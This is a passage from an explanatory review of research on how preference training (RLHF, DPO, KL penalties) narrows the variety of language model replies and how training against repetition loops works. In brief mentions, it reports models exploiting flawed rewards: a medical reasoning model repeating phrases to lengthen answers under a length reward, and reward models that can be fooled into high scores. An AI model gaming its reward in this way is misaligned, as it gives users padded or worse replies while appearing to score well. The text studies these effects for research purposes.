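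The experiments mainly compared the new method with a different alternative, training with DPO and then raising the temperature. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 messages. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and their method gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations. It also beat cleverer ways of sampling from the DPO model in six of the nine. High temperatures tended to produce gibberish, such as a story about a doctor that breaks off into fragments of computer code. The new method avoided this, although the quality of its replies also fell as diversity rose.

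In a separate test on mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but the more varied model beat it by 10% on the hardest grade-school problems when 128 attempts were allowed. A model replying to a grieving user gets one attempt, which is closer to the easy case.

### When the target itself has one peak

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of variety, which researchers often describe as a failure of training, is often built into the training objective. More computing power or a better algorithm would then only bring the model closer to a narrow target. They count a target as varied if it gives every high-reward reply a high probability, and they identify common settings in which the target is not varied.

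Some training runs use a very weak KL penalty, with β set to 0.001. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two replies that were equally likely before training about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so no sample of realistic size would include the worse one.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. If two replies score the same, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure because a good but rare reply never becomes as likely as an equally good common one. This seems less worrying for chat. If all three good replies to the bereaved user scored 1.0, they would end up at 44%, 28% and 28%, the same proportions as before with the loop removed. If one of several equally scored replies dominates the others after such training, it must already have done so in the reference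 model.

When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, β decides which reply wins. Two replies come out equally likely when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

In a simulation, a familiar reply had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, while a less familiar one had a reward of 1.0 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. The equation predicts that the model will switch from favoring the first to favoring the second as the penalty weight β falls below about 0.13. In training, the model favored the familiar reply at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. A weak penalty therefore doesn't always entrench the stock reply, but if judges prefer an unusual reply, the model can end up giving users that one every time.

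Some developers measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(π_ref ‖ π), because it has a reputation for preserving variety. The solution is then βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the four possible replies to the bereaved user have probabilities of 79%, 10%, 10% and 1%. The replies are a little more varied than under the standard penalty, but the loop is about a thousand times as common.

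GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to change the rewards. Their method sets a threshold for a good reply and then adds just enough reward to the less likely good replies to make all the good replies equally probable. With a threshold of 0.8, the rewards for the two alternatives to the stock reply would rise from 0.8 to 1.047, and each of the three replies would have a probability of about a third. They report that this improves both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. The method relies on the threshold to separate good replies from bad ones, so any bad reply that the reward model mistakenly scores above it gets the same boost.

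### A preference for typical text

All of this takes the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the rewards themselves lean towards stock replies, because people like text that is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α (unrelated to the one in Soft Preference Learning) is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal model gives

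π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

So even among equally good replies, where the standard formula would keep the old proportions, any positive α favors those that were already common.

To measure α, the researchers used a public dataset in which people had rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of replies to the same message with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more typical reply as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using a Llama model to measure typicality and 0.65 using a GLM model, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a reply one standard deviation less typical.

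This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence that they favor it because it is typical. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, grammar or organization. Clear and grammatical replies are both more probable and more helpful, so a preference for them is worth learning.

Another problem is that the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the exponent in the formula applies to the whole reply. For a one-word answer the two are the same, and α = 0.57 with β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7. Three equally good cat names with shares of 44%, 28% and 28% would end up at 92%, 4% and 4%. For a 200-token reply, the same bias is 200 times weaker on the whole-reply scale, so the exponent is only 1.03 and the leading share rises from 44% to 45%. The bias could therefore explain why models keep suggesting Smokey as a cat's name much better than why long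 supportive replies resemble one another.

The proposed fix needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The reasoning is that a request for one joke keeps returning the same most typical joke, but even the most typical list of five has to contain different ones. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests and recovered 66.8% of the diversity the model had before post-training. Quality, as scored by another model, fell slightly with the basic version of the prompt, for example from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories.

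For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for several at once. Human raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 89.8% coverage when asked for a plain list and 84.3% when asked for a list with probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well with either request.

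The method has also had one test in conversation. Models played potential donors talking with a fundraiser, drafted several possible replies at each turn and picked one. Their language became more varied and closer to that of real participants, with fewer empty pleasantries at the end. This suggests the models could still produce varied replies, whatever had narrowed their usual output. It doesn't show what caused the narrowing, because drafting several replies would restore variety whether small majorities or typicality bias had reduced it.

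### Reward for length

A bias towards long replies is easier to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length alone, they grouped replies by length and measured the improvement within each group. They also trained a version rewarded only for closeness to a longer target length. Language models acting as judges compared both versions with the SFT model.

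| Data | Average tokens, SFT to RLHF | Reward gain due to length | Wins against SFT, learned reward | Wins against SFT, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 to 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 to 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that did not depend on the content of the replies worked about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated judges may themselves have favored longer replies, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT replies produced even longer conversational replies, averaging 117 tokens, and these won only 52% of the time.

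The preferred reply was the longer one in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had learned very little from most pairs and based their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, largely on length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similarly strong link between score and length in a reward model trained on dialogue about helpfulness and harmlessness. Balancing the data by length helped with technical questions, where replies became shorter and won more often. On the conversational data, balancing barely reduced the correlation, and the resulting model lost to one trained with ordinary RLHF.

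Longer supportive replies use more tactics at once, which leaves little that the next reply can do differently. A model could also pad its replies by repeating itself. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages this, since repetitive text would differ from the SFT model's usual output. When they removed the penalty from the length-only version, its win rate on conversations fell from 64% to 51%. But because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely, the penalty should discourage starting a loop much more than continuing one.

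### Why judges may overlook a repeated move

The formula can produce repetition across turns even if no judge prefers repetition. Suppose the bereaved user sends three messages, and each time the model chooses among the same kinds of reply with the same rewards. The chance that all three replies are stock condolences rises from 6% (0.40³) before training to 63% afterwards. The user, who reads all three, will easily notice narrowing that no one could detect in a single reply.

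Judges could prevent this if they marked down a move that the model had just used. The message they see normally includes the earlier conversation, so they have the information. The difficulty is that they compare two candidates for the same turn, and both often come from the same model. Suppose that opening with "That sounds really hard" for the third time makes a reply worse by an amount c. If both candidates open that way, the gap between their scores is

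(r₁ − c) − (r₂ − c) = r₁ − r₂

When both replies in a pair begin with the same stock opening, the penalty for it cancels, and the reward model learns nothing about the opening from that pair. If the model uses the opening 80% of the time, both replies will have it in 64% of pairs. A judge can penalize the repetition only in the 32% of pairs where one reply has the opening and the other doesn't, and even there the replies will differ in other ways that may seem more important.

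A judge also reads the conversation as an outsider, perhaps in under a minute, and hasn't already received the same comforting sentence twice. A reply that acknowledges the person's feelings is usually a safe choice when judged on its own.

This argument is about how judges probably behave, which the formula doesn't determine. The sensitivity that turns a slight preference into near-uniformity would also turn a slight dislike of repetition into variety. If the stock condolence's reward fell by 0.3 once the model had used it, its chance of appearing again in the next reply would drop from 86% to 23%. Judges would need to prefer each alternative to the repeated condolence only 52% of the time to produce this drop.

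### What the formula cannot settle

The predictions depend on rewards that nobody observes directly. A reward gap of 0.2 between two kind replies leads to a very different model than a gap of 0.02, but a reward model trained on noisy comparisons may not distinguish them. The reward model can also be badly wrong about particular replies. Learned rewards always contain some error, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common. A model could then earn a high score with replies that are no better than before.

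Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal model, so the updates along the way can matter as much as the ideal itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze training without a KL penalty and find that common outcomes get larger updates simply because they are common. Suppose the three good replies to the bereaved user all score 1 and the loop scores 0. Each good reply then scores 0.1 above the average of 0.9. Its update is that advantage times its probability, which is 0.04 for the stock reply and 0.025 for each of the others, so the stock reply's lead grows although it is no better.

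Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. If a KL penalty is added, equally rewarded replies keep their original proportions in the ideal solution, but a model trained briefly with a weak penalty may never get near that solution. DPO's loss depends only on how the two replies in each pair compare, so a limited set of pairs may not determine a single best model, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

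Finally, the formula starts from the reference model, however varied or narrow that model already is. If SFT had already given "Smokey" an 80% share of cat names, preference training with equal rewards would leave it at 80%, and anyone who tested only the finished model might wrongly blame preference training. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a conference presentation, Slocum and colleagues state that SFT models do not lose diversity in this way, while *Verbalized Sampling* says that SFT can overfit to its examples and that rigid chat formats restrict models further. Identifying which stage reduced the variety requires measuring it before and after each one.

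## Experiments on repetition within a reply

When researchers train a model on pairs in which the rejected reply loops and the preferred reply doesn't, loops become much rarer. Training on people's overall preferences is less dependable, and in one experiment it increased a group of errors that included repetition. The formula for the ideal model predicts that loops will almost vanish if they have low rewards, so how clearly the training data penalize loops probably explains much of the difference.

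### Pairs built to penalize loops

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used preference-based training to reduce repetition in two of their company's chat models, with 7 billion and 29 billion parameters. They followed a method from DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM. First, they searched an archive of their models' replies for loops. A reply contained "repetitions" if a stretch of more than 20 characters appeared at least seven times, or if a stretch of more than 100 characters appeared at least twice in a row. It contained a "cycle" if the model kept repeating text until it reached its length limit. They then generated clean replies to the same messages and paired them with the looping ones, producing about 40,000 pairs.

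DPO tends to work better on replies that the model could have written itself, so they filtered the pairs by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. For each type of task, they found the perplexity that 95% of the model's own replies stayed below. They kept a pair only if both replies were under that limit. About 7,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger one. The table shows the share of replies with each fault before and after DPO:

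| Model | Repetitions, SFT | Repetitions, DPO | Cycles, SFT | Cycles, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 11.7% | 3.55% | 2.19% | 0.42% |
| 29 billion | 20.43% | 8.71% | 9.41% | 2.42% |

The test messages tended to set off loops, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably lower. Repetitions fell by 57% in the larger model, which looped more often at the start, and by 70% in the smaller one. Kutalev and Markoff don't report results for a model trained on the clean replies alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra good examples and not from the rejected loops.

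Wang, Zou and Min (2025) report a more dramatic result on a task far from conversation. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, they used a language model to explain the program code behind bank transactions. The model wrote business rules, listed the methods a piece of code called, and produced flowcharts in a diagram language. With greedy decoding, it sometimes got stuck in a loop on each of the three tasks. Jobs that normally took 28 minutes could take as long as 160.

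For the DPO pairs, the researchers used correct outputs as the preferred replies and outputs that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as the rejected ones. Training cut the share of looping outputs from 60% to 2% for method lists and from 45% to zero for flowcharts. For business rules, the share fell to zero from between 13% and 30%.

These tests used only 25, 28 and 30 cases respectively. One case in 25 is 4%, so the 2% can't be a simple count from a single run. The range for business rules comes from two runs before training, in which the model looped on 4 and then 9 of 30 cases. Even zero loops in 30 cases is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The falls from 60% and 45% are still much too large to be due to chance.

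Besides DPO, beam search worked, and it needed no retraining. With five candidates and set to stop once five outputs were complete, it eliminated loops in 20 runs. The usual penalty on tokens that have already appeared worked only for business rules, probably because a correct flowchart has to repeat some words. The diagram language closes each condition with "endif", so a flowchart with six conditions needs six of them. The penalty discourages these necessary repetitions as much as the excess ones in a loop, whereas the preferred replies in DPO contain the right number.

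### Side effects of training against loops

DPO can teach a model any consistent difference between preferred and rejected replies, including ones the researchers didn't intend. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *One Byte, One Token* after converting the open model Qwen3.8-27B to read and write single bytes instead of ordinary tokens. A repeated 8-gram appeared in 46% of the converted model's answers, compared with 6% of a commercial model's answers to the same questions.

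The researchers had the model write 61,600 replies and sorted them with fixed rules. A reply was bad if it reached the length limit, had a repetition rate of at least 10% or repeated whole sentences. Clean replies had to stop on their own, contain almost no repetition and follow a style guide. DPO on 4,460 pairs cut the share of bad replies from 11.9% to 7.7%. However, the model's accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and its average output grew from 1,198 tokens to 3,681, although the preferred reply was shorter in 99% of pairs.

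Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 92.7%, by fine-tuning the model on its own short, correct answers before DPO. A further round cut the share of bad replies to 0.2%, but the model had mostly stopped reasoning before it answered. In 211 of the 252 answers with a reasoning section, that section was shorter than 60 characters.

The problem came from the rule for choosing pairs, which preferred the shortest clean reply. The shortest replies tended to be those without reasoning. The researchers later changed the rule so that the two replies in a pair had similar lengths and the preferred one kept a reasonable amount of reasoning. A small dataset caused a different problem, an increase in repetition after DPO on only 218 pairs.

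Something similar could happen in a supportive conversation. Looping replies are usually long, so a model trained to avoid them might learn to be brief with a grieving user. A falling loop rate wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would also need to check the length and content of the replies that don't loop.

DPO can cause repetition. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open Llama 3 models, describes replies that repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected the formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a reply. Complete replies have this marker whether or not judges preferred them, so DPO raises its probability in the preferred reply and lowers it in the rejected one. The model may not stop when it should if the net effect is to lower the probability, or may stop too soon if the net effect is to raise it.

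To fix this, Meta left the formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. It also added an SFT loss on the preferred replies, weighted at 0.2, to keep those replies from becoming less probable during training.

Ignoring more than the formatting tokens can make repetition worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue about autism interventions, tested ignoring every token that the preferred and rejected replies shared, and the resulting model wrote longer and more repetitive replies. The researchers concluded that the model needs the shared tokens for context, even though they don't distinguish the better reply from the worse one.

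### When people simply choose the better reply

In ordinary preference training, judges pick the better reply for any reason. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared this with feedback on specific errors. The task was long-form question answering, not chat. The model, T5-large, received a question and some reference passages and wrote an answer of a few sentences. It has about 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

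The researchers first trained the model on 1,000 example answers and then continued with one of two kinds of reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF used one reward model to score whole answers. In fine-grained RLHF, workers marked the faulty parts of an answer, and three reward models learned to detect different faults. One scored each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness.

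The researchers used the error detectors to estimate how often each model made mistakes on the test questions:

| Training | Clauses with irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sentences with factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary RLHF | 51.8% | 21.9% |
| SFT, then fine-grained RLHF | 48.7% | 18.4% |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers more accurate but slightly more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, as rated by an automatic detector. Workers who checked the answers to 200 test questions also found more of these errors after ordinary RLHF than after SFT alone, and the fewest after fine-grained RLHF. The workers' result deserves more weight because the detector agreed with human labels only about 70% of the time, and fine-grained RLHF had trained the model to score well on that detector.

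This is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF causes loops. Wu and colleagues didn't count repetition separately, and irrelevance may account for most of the increase. When they removed the reward for avoiding these errors from fine-grained RLHF, the average answer grew from 102 tokens to 179, the model copied large amounts of text from the passages, and the estimated error rate rose from 48% to 75% of clauses. Rewards for completeness and accuracy apparently favor answers padded with background information.

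Targeting one kind of error also made another more common. Raising the weight on the clause-level reward from 0.3 to 0.4 cut irrelevance, repetition and incoherence to 36.3% of clauses, but factual errors rose from 18.4% to 24.0% of sentences. A developer who targets repetition still has to decide how much accuracy or detail to give up.

Almost any judge would reject a looping reply, but training on overall preferences does little to reduce loops, partly because they are rare in the data. Kutalev and Markoff's smaller model produced loops in 2.19% of its replies, even on messages chosen because they set off loops. If researchers paired its replies at random, only about 4% of the pairs would contrast a looping reply with one that had no loop. Every pair in Kutalev and Markoff's targeted dataset had this contrast.

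Another reason is that the reward model may learn the judges' preferences badly. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it matched people's choices in only 57.2% of comparisons, barely better than guessing. Kutalev and Markoff's reward model was especially inaccurate when people preferred the shorter reply, matching their choices only 44.4% of the time on chat messages of this kind. A reward model this biased towards length could give a long, repetitive reply a good score.

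The most useful experiment would compare a model trained on ordinary preferences with the same model trained on pairs that target loops. Kutalev and Markoff nearly did this. They also trained their 7-billion-parameter model on about 11,000 ordinary comparisons of its own replies, and the resulting model beat the SFT model 64 to 36 in side-by-side judgments. But they didn't report how often it looped.

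### Loops in current models

Preference-trained models can still loop on difficult problems. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested open models on competition mathematics with greedy decoding. Several chat models rarely looped, but Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did, despite its DPO training. A related reasoning model looped more often, on 54% of attempts. DeepSeek made it by training the pretrained Llama model, not the chat version, on solutions from its larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

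Microsoft's Phi-4 models show how much the training examples matter. The ordinary Phi-4 chat model barely looped. Microsoft then used SFT to train it on more than 1.4 million examples, mostly long solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the resulting model looped on 43% of its attempts. An attempt counted as looping if the same 30-word sequence appeared at least 20 times. In some loops, the model had already found the answer but kept writing that it was about to present it.

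Microsoft also released a version with additional reinforcement learning, which looped 45% of the time, essentially the same rate. This result doesn't test preference training because, according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), fixed rules supplied the reward, mainly by checking whether the answer was correct. The reward included a penalty for repeated five-word sequences, but its weight was only an eighth of that given to the accuracy component, and training lasted 90 steps. Developers also normally sample with some randomness during reinforcement learning to get varied attempts at each problem. Loops are much rarer with such sampling than under greedy decoding, so there may have been few for the penalty to correct.

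Results from another pair of models are more favorable to reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, looped on 4% of attempts, while a Qwen model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions looped on 37%. The two models also differed in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

SFT on the outputs of a model that rarely loops doesn't reliably prevent loops. Of two smaller models trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, the larger looped on 10% of attempts and the smaller on 30%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but both models still wrote much longer solutions than QwQ-32B. A chatbot that samples with some randomness might therefore rarely loop word for word but still repeat the same points.

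Developers of reasoning models often add a direct penalty for repetition because their other rewards don't prevent it. In *Gazal-R1* (2025), a reward based on length led a medical reasoning model to repeat phrases to make its answers longer, so the developers penalized repeated three-word sequences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a similar penalty for small reasoning models, partly to discourage loops early in training.

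Such penalties can also damage good answers. *HAPO* (2025), which presents a method for making reasoning shorter, tested a penalty on repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5% to 9% on three sets of mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the penalty may have been too strong and proposes giving it less weight or counting only longer sequences.

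## Comparisons of the same model before and after preference training

Some developers publish two versions of a model, one saved after SFT and one after preference training. Comparing them is the most direct test of what preference training adds. Judges usually prefer the later version's replies. Its replies to any one message also tend to be more alike in meaning, but SFT has often already removed most of the variety in replies to chat-like messages.

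### The first controlled comparison

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF, starting from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They also tried best-of-16, which generates sixteen replies with the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-16 uses human preferences without further training the chat model, which helps separate the effect of the preferences from that of reinforcement learning.

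One task was summarizing Reddit posts. The SFT model was trained on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, and the reward model was trained on about 64,000 comparisons. The other task was following instructions, for which the researchers used models that another team had trained for the AlpacaFarm project. GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each output with a reference answer.

Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) outperformed models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both summarization and instruction following, including on inputs unlike the training data. When the models summarized news articles instead of Reddit posts, the quality of their summaries fell by a similar amount, so the RLHF models stayed ahead but did not generalize better. On instructions with several steps, performance fell much more for the SFT models than for the RLHF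 models. This difference matters for chatbots because their users often make unfamiliar requests.

RLHF improved the summaries but made them less varied. The RLHF model's sixteen summaries of a single post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning, though NLI diversity, the score based on contradiction and implication, did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues regard as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input. The pattern was the same in five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models.

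Best-of-16 was about as varied across posts as SFT, or more so, in both wording and meaning, so the reward model's scoring alone can't explain the drop. One likely reason is that picking the best of sixteen replies can make a reply at most sixteen times as probable as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. At β = 0.05, the value used in this experiment, the formula for the ideal model multiplies the odds of one reply over another by about 55 when its reward is only 0.2 higher.

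These diversity results are all for summaries. In early tests on instruction following, which is much closer to chat, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, might have missed one. They also noted that RLHF models write longer replies, which distorts most diversity scores.

The training examples suggest another explanation. The summarization model learned from examples written by people, while the AlpacaFarm SFT model learned to imitate replies from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The AlpacaFarm model may therefore have inherited an RLHF model's narrow range before its own preference training began.

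Kirk and colleagues also found that per-input diversity fell when they raised β, the KL penalty coefficient, although in theory a larger β preserves more variety. Quality fell too, as expected. Real training can stop far from the ideal solution, which may explain the drop in diversity. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that a stronger KL penalty will give them more varied replies.

### Which stage removes the variety

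Karouzos and colleagues list three later studies that disagreed about which training stage reduced diversity. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, and Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models and data, so the training method may not have caused the losses.

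To compare stages more carefully, Karouzos and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. It comes in three lines that begin with the same pretrained model:

- Think is a reasoning model. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed.
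- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data were about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Its 260,000 DPO pairs included some that a GPT model had judged and some from conversations with several turns.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and goes straight to reinforcement learning.

Think and Instruct also end with a round of reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from checkable results, so that round says little about preferences. The researchers gave each model the same 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and drew 16 outputs per message at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table shows how each stage changed embedding distance, the measure of variety in meaning, in percentage points of the pretrained model's score:

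| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the pretrained model. The Think model had only 38% of the original variety left at that point. A second round of SFT, on broader examples, raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. The rise during the second round is evidence that imitation does not always narrow a model.

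DPO's effect also looks larger when measured as a share of the variety left after SFT. It removed about 37% of that variety in the Instruct line and about 11% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little variety after SFT that DPO could hardly reduce it further. They attribute the early collapse to the two-teacher data and recommend collecting examples from more models. Their explanation is plausible, but each line is a single training run, and the lines differ in more than the number of teachers.

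These results also don't rule out that preference training may have caused some of the loss of variety during SFT. Many of the Instruct examples came from GPT models that had already been trained on human preferences. If those models gave near-identical replies, a model that imitated them would learn to do the same, and the table would list the loss under SFT. The AlpacaFarm comparison has the same problem. Avoiding it would require SFT examples written by people, as in the Reddit experiment, where preference training did reduce variety.

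The DPO stage is also an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred reply is simply the one from the larger of two models, so some of the 23 points may reflect the larger model's tendencies more than human raters' preferences.

RL-Zero kept almost all its variety but improved much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. On PRISM, a set of messages about contested topics, a judge preferred RL-Zero's replies to those of the pretrained model between 52% and 63% of the time, depending on the version. The judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' replies to the pretrained model's more than 90% of the time.

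### Results on chat-like messages

The averages over 15 tasks include a lot of mathematics, code and summarization. Three of the tasks are closer to what people send a chatbot. Alpaca consists of open-ended instructions, PRISM tests whether a model has settled on one view of contested topics, and WildBench contains difficult requests from real users. These are the embedding distances that Karouzos and colleagues report for each:

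| Model | Alpaca | PRISM | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.319 | 0.408 | 0.335 |
| Think after SFT | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Think after DPO | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.122 |

Even in the Instruct line, most of the loss of variety on these messages came before DPO. On WildBench, SFT reduced variety by 61% relative to the pretrained model, and DPO reduced it by only another 2 points. On PRISM, SFT reduced it by 65% and DPO by another 11 points. The large DPO effect in the Instruct average comes mainly from other tasks, especially news summaries, where embedding distance fell by about two thirds or more.

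The pretrained model's measured variety is inflated, though, because it has never learned to answer messages. It may continue a request as if it were a forum thread or a list of similar requests, and these continuations count as variety. Some of the drop during SFT therefore comes from the model learning to reply. For someone choosing between an SFT model and one that also had preference training, the drop after SFT matters more. DPO made Instruct's replies 32% less varied than the SFT model's on PRISM, 29% on Alpaca and 5% on WildBench.

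The Vendi score estimates how many distinct replies there are among the sixteen. On PRISM, it fell from 4.6 for the pretrained model to 2.0 after Instruct's SFT and 1.7 after DPO. On WildBench, it was 1.9 both before and after DPO.

Wording moved in the other direction, with replies expressing similar content in more varied ways. EAD, the length-corrected count of different word sequences, rose on PRISM from 0.24 to 0.68 during Instruct's SFT and to 0.72 during DPO. The low starting score might partly reflect looping, since repetition within a reply also lowers EAD and replies could run to 32,768 tokens. The study's measures don't separate repetition within a reply from repetition across replies.

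The evidence on opinions is less clear. Instruct's NLI diversity on PRISM fell from 1.09 to 0.93 during SFT, so its replies no longer contradicted one another on balance. DPO then raised it slightly, to 0.97. On this measure, preference training did not push the model further towards a single position.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's replies were less varied because it reasons before answering. They blocked the reasoning and concluded that variety did not recover. That conclusion holds for chat-like messages, where the finished model's embedding distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 while its WildBench quality score fell from 4.6 to 1.4. It doesn't hold for summaries of Reddit posts, where embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, although the summaries also became much worse.

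### Fewer errors or a narrower range

Some of the lost variety may have been just wrong answers, which tend to differ from right ones. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained among correct outputs on six tasks with checkable answers.

Less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, 38% on a second set, and between 57% and 64% on mathematics. The figure was highest, at 83%, on instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, so the narrowing there was mostly real. Of the six sets of tasks, these instructions are the closest to ordinary chat.

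These percentages cover the whole of post-training. The published figures for each stage allow the same check on DPO alone. The next table gives them for the Instruct line, with embedding distance calculated over correct answers only:

| Task | Accuracy, SFT to DPO | Variety among correct answers, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73% to 77% | 0.098 to 0.137 |
| Algebra | 56% to 51% | 0.110 to 0.067 |
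| Geometry | 26% to 23% | 0.140 to 0.082 |
| Checkable instructions | 79% to 79% | 0.171 to 0.155 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 63% to 73% | 0.109 to 0.095 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 32% to 33% | 0.098 to 0.059 |

Correct answers became more alike after DPO on five of the six tasks. On algebra and geometry, DPO also made the model less accurate, so the removal of errors can't explain the loss of variety. On school mathematics, accuracy rose and solutions became more varied. In the Think line, the changes were mostly small and mixed.

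Shypula and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion by counting outputs that are both good and different from one another. They compared SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task, and on 100 story prompts. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means preference training raised the score, and a value beyond 0.8 in either direction counts as large.

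| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Good and different outputs | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety of meaning, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

The claim that preference training increases useful variety is based on the second row. Many more of the preference-trained models' programs ran than the SFT models' programs, but the ones that ran were less varied, with more duplicates (d = −1.31).

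The gain was also less certain for DPO than for reinforcement learning. With DPO alone, the number of good and different programs rose by 0.39, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.27), although the number of such stories clearly rose, by 0.96. Reinforcement learning produced increases of 2.49 and 2.76. But the Tülu 3 models in those comparisons had already been through DPO, and their reinforcement learning rewarded checkable answers, so the larger gains are weak evidence about training on human preferences.

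Both studies are consistent with preference training making a larger share of outputs good but making the good ones more alike. Someone who asks for thirty story ideas and throws away the bad ones may therefore have more to choose from, but someone who already found the SFT model's replies acceptable gets less variety.

As in PRISM, the stories' vocabulary became richer while their themes converged. Someone who read only one of these stories might reasonably call it less repetitive than the SFT model's story, and would notice the shared plot only after reading several.

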